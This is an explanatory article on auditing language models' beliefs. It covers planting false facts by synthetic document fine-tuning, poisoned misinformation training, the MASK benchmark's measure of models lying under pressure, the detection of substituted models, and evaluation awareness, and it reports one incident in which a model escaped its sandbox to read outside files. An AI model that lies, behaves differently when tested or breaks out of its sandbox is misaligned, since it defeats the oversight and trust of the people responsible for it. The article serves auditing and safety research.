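One way to plant a falsehood is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on machine-written documents that all take the false fact for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to make Llama 3.3 70B believe, for example, that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F:

1. They describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the false fact is true, with background and consequences.
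2. A language model plans and writes documents that fit this world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then criticizes and revises them.
3. The researchers put a tag in front of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these measures, the model brings up the planted fact in unrelated conversations.
4. They train the model on 40,000 documents of each kind.

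They then measured how deeply the model believed the fact. They gave it tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. They told it that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and they had a second model argue against it for four turns. Finally, they tested whether probes could distinguish the planted facts from true ones.

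| Kind of false fact | Example | Survives challenge? | Can a specially trained probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of countries, in January 2025 | mostly | no |
| earlier event | the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | mostly | in 2 of 5 cases |
| subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | mostly | generally yes |
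| blatant error | gravity follows an inverse cube law | often not | generally yes |

The special probe was trained on labeled examples from a smaller model that held 20 planted falsehoods and 20 planted truths. An auditor wouldn't have these examples. An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, usually classified the planted statement as true and the original fact as false. Letting a model reason for longer didn't help either. One model's reasoning included the usual advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

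Planted false beliefs are probably the best argument for an outside reference. An auditor can easily elicit such a belief because the model's answers express it openly and consistently, but neither that consistency nor an ordinary probe indicates that it is false. But the reference must contain the relevant fact. BRICS membership fits easily into a triple, while a general knowledge graph is unlikely to include how hot an oven should be or what Roman concrete absorbs.

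A false fact supplied in the prompt is easier to dislodge than one the model was trained on. Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandoned such prompted beliefs when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that even models specially trained to accept facts from the prompt gave in to push-back more readily than models trained on the facts themselves.

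### From a false answer to a false decision

An auditor who finds a planted fact still doesn't know how much harm it does. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then had them play a game. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the planted one. The model, which can't see the board, answers seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers.

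Of the two capitals, the models gave the planted one the higher probability as the end of a sentence in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, the rule picked the planted capital only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than after matching training on true statements. The rule can correct one wrong answer in seven, but this explains only part of the gap between the direct comparison and the game. In the smallest model, the answer to a single question that separated the two capitals matched the planted one on just 42.4% of boards.

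A model can also prefer the true answer when asked directly but use the false one in its choices, which is more worrying for an audit. When the researchers used half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so an auditor who asked directly would have passed those facts. Yet those 15 facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice switched from the true capital to the planted one. Two models with truthful training differed in this way on only about three boards.

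Slocum and colleagues found that planted facts affected later tasks much more strongly. They used a larger model than any of these eight, and tens of thousands of varied documents instead of short statements about capitals. They found that this variety was a main reason beliefs carried over to other tasks. Some of the planted capitals may not be beliefs in the working sense, since the models' answers changed so much with the format.

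Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police reported that 183 people had faced legal action, including 24 charged over deliberately lit fires. The posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Models trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. The models often repeated the arson claim without the number, so an auditor who checked only for "183" would have missed most of the effect.

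### Why an audit needs a target

All of these researchers knew which fact to ask about. An auditor who doesn't could sample an extracted knowledge base at random, but the odds are poor. If k of N triples are affected and the auditor draws n of them:

Chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − k ÷ N)<sup>n</sup>

GPTKB 2.0, which Hu and colleagues extracted from GPT-5.1, has 38.4 million triples. Suppose 50 of them come from a planted belief.

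| Triples checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 12% |
| 1 million | 73% |
| 2.3 million | 95% |

Even the largest sample would contain only about three of the planted triples. People who checked GPTKB 2.0 rated 2% of its triples false, so the same sample would contain around 46,000 ordinary errors, and nothing would distinguish the three planted triples from them. The calculation also assumes that the collection includes the planted belief, which an open request doesn't guarantee.

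An audit aimed at one subject needs far fewer checks. GPTKB 2.0 has about 38 triples for each entity the model was asked about. If an auditor suspects that someone has tampered with the model's beliefs about a company, and 100 entities cover the company, its products and its managers, the auditor has about 3,800 triples to consider. If all 50 planted triples are among them, 230 random draws have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A small team could also check all 3,800.

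The suspicion that a model holds a false belief has to come from outside the audit, for example from who would profit from the belief, from a known campaign of false web pages, or from users' complaints. An auditor can also compare two versions of a model on the same subject, but the differences are meaningful only if they are larger than those between repeated runs of one version.

### Error or dishonesty

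A knowledge graph can show that a model's statement is false, but not whether the model knew it was false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates these two questions by first establishing what the model believes and then checking whether it says something else under pressure. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples has a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%).

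1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions check that the belief is consistent.
3. A judge model extracts the answer from each response.
4. A program compares the statement under pressure with the belief, which measures honesty, and the belief with the known answer, which measures accuracy.

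If the neutral answers disagree, the model counts as having no belief, and if it evades the question under pressure, this doesn't count as a lie. Applied to the capital of Uganda, the method distinguishes four cases:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Result of looking up the second answer | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala | Kampala | correct | yes | yes |
| Kampala | Entebbe | wrong | yes | no |
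| Entebbe | Entebbe | wrong | no | yes |
| Entebbe | Kampala | correct | no | no |

An audit that looks up only the second answer can't distinguish the liar in the second row from the honestly mistaken model in the third. It also passes the model in the last row, which tells the truth by accident.

Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Among ten leading models in early 2025, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These rates are out of date. *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives a MASK honesty score of 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It is a guide to the model's April 2026 system card, the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a new model.

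"Lying" is a broad term here. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), MASK's six kinds of pressure include requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and requests to write disinformation. A model that complies does something wrong, but it may be obeying its user rather than deceiving them.

MASK's weakness for oversight is that it treats the answer a model gives without pressure as the model's belief. If a model told the same lie with or without pressure, MASK would classify it as honest but mistaken. A truth probe might detect the lie if the auditor has access to the model's activations.

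### Which model is answering?

The results of an audit apply only to the model that the auditor tested, and users can't always be sure that they are getting it. Many buy access through resellers, who can save money by quietly passing requests to a cheaper model. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, which stands for "Knowledge Boundary as Fingerprint", detect this by using facts that the genuine model barely knows:

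1. The auditor has the genuine model, reached through a trusted route, propose obscure facts with numerical answers.
2. The auditor repeats the questions under different settings and keeps those to which the answer stays the same, even if it is wrong.
3. Another round of questions measures how often the genuine model departs from its own recorded answers. A cautious upper estimate of this rate is called p₀.
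4. The auditor puts the questions to the reseller's service and counts the answers that don't match the record.

If k of n answers don't match, the auditor calculates how likely at least k mismatches would be at a rate of p₀:

p = P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀

The test flags the service if p is below 5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the genuine model's answers differed from its record on about three of 224 questions, which gives a p₀ of about 4.4%, or ten mismatches. One reseller had about 12 mismatches and passed. The test flagged two others, which had 30 and 98.

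Obscure facts work best for checking whether a model is the genuine one, because different models give too many of the same answers about well-known facts. In a comparison of four models, each reproduced 84% to 93% of its own answers near the limit of its knowledge, while the others matched only 44% to 79% of them. Because the test measures agreement with the genuine model, it needs no knowledge graph, and a stable false belief is as useful as a true one.

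The test detected all 155 substitutions by models in the same or a lower price class, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 services, six of which advertised Claude models. Testing a service that claims to offer GPT-6 Astra, one of the most expensive models in the study, costs about $0.67 once the questions have been generated. A flag shows that the answers differ from the reference, but according to Fang and colleagues, finding out why requires further evidence. A reseller that recognized the questions could evade the test by sending only those to the genuine model, although the auditor can keep generating new ones.

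### What a model leaves unsaid

Most of these uses depend on the model answering as it normally would. A model may omit facts it has stored because its training discourages discussing the subject, or because it detects a test and behaves differently.

The empty lists that GPT-5.4 returned for 32 of 100 people look like withheld beliefs. In the nine other categories that Giordano and Razniewski tested, it returned at most 16 empty lists per 100 subjects, and when it did make statements about people, the evidence supported 81.6% of them. Protecting people's privacy would be a good reason to withhold beliefs, but an auditor who took the empty lists for ignorance would probably be wrong about many of them. An auditor could see the same empty list if a model were withholding a belief that matters.

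Models that recognize tests are a growing problem. Anthropic reports that statements that the model is being evaluated appear significantly more often in the output of Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, than in that of earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and advises readers to weigh that absence together with the card's findings on evaluation awareness.

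An audit therefore gives much stronger evidence when it finds a false belief than when it finds none. A false belief that recurs across many wordings of a question is a real finding, whether or not the model detects that it is being tested. An auditor can strengthen a clean result by putting questions inside ordinary tasks, as Slocum and colleagues did with the smart oven, and by checking the model's activations where possible.

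Even a complete and honest audit would not cover the model's aims. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test by an outside partner in which the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. The model could read those files only because it was right about the flaw. Correcting a model's false beliefs can make it better at whatever it is trying to do, including things its overseers don't want.

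### What developers publish

Developers report factual accuracy mostly as scores on sets of questions. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, compared with about 46% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and so gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

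A single score can hide such a shift. *Behold Mythos!* reports that in independent testing Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall but 15th on a measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A user who can't check the answers may care more about the second result.

Some scores are also hard to interpret. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticize the GPT-6 Astra card for giving "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test. The card omits the number of questions.

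None of this is a belief audit, because the scores don't identify which falsehoods a model holds. No major developer appears to have published a knowledge base extracted from its own model, or a systematic comparison of the model's statements with a knowledge graph. University researchers extracted the large public collections from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1.

### Should regulators require a belief audit?

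The best argument for requiring such audits is that existing tests miss errors. Alber and colleagues' poisoned models passed the usual benchmarks. A published collection of the kind *Epistemic Twins* proposes would let doctors, journalists or competitors search for errors in subjects they know. It would also be cheap, since the model calls for GPTKB 2.0 cost about $7,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

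Checking the statements would cost far more than collecting them, which is a problem for a general requirement. A developer could publish 38 million triples, report that 95% of a sample were true, and satisfy the rule while a planted belief went unnoticed. Readers might take the report as certifying that the model is safe, although it wouldn't measure the model's honesty or aims. The developer would also be publishing false statements about living people.

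A required score would also give developers a reason to fix the answers that auditors check and leave the rest. Tian and Rizoiu's results suggest this could happen even without bad intent. When they retrained models on the true facts, the direct answers recovered, but the decisions that depended on them did not.

A narrower rule would be easier to justify. A regulator could, for example, require an outside audit of models sold for medical use, covering a defined list of drugs and diseases and using a specialist knowledge graph and questions that the developer hasn't seen. The audit should include tasks that require the model to use the facts, and the report should state how many of the model's claims could not be checked.
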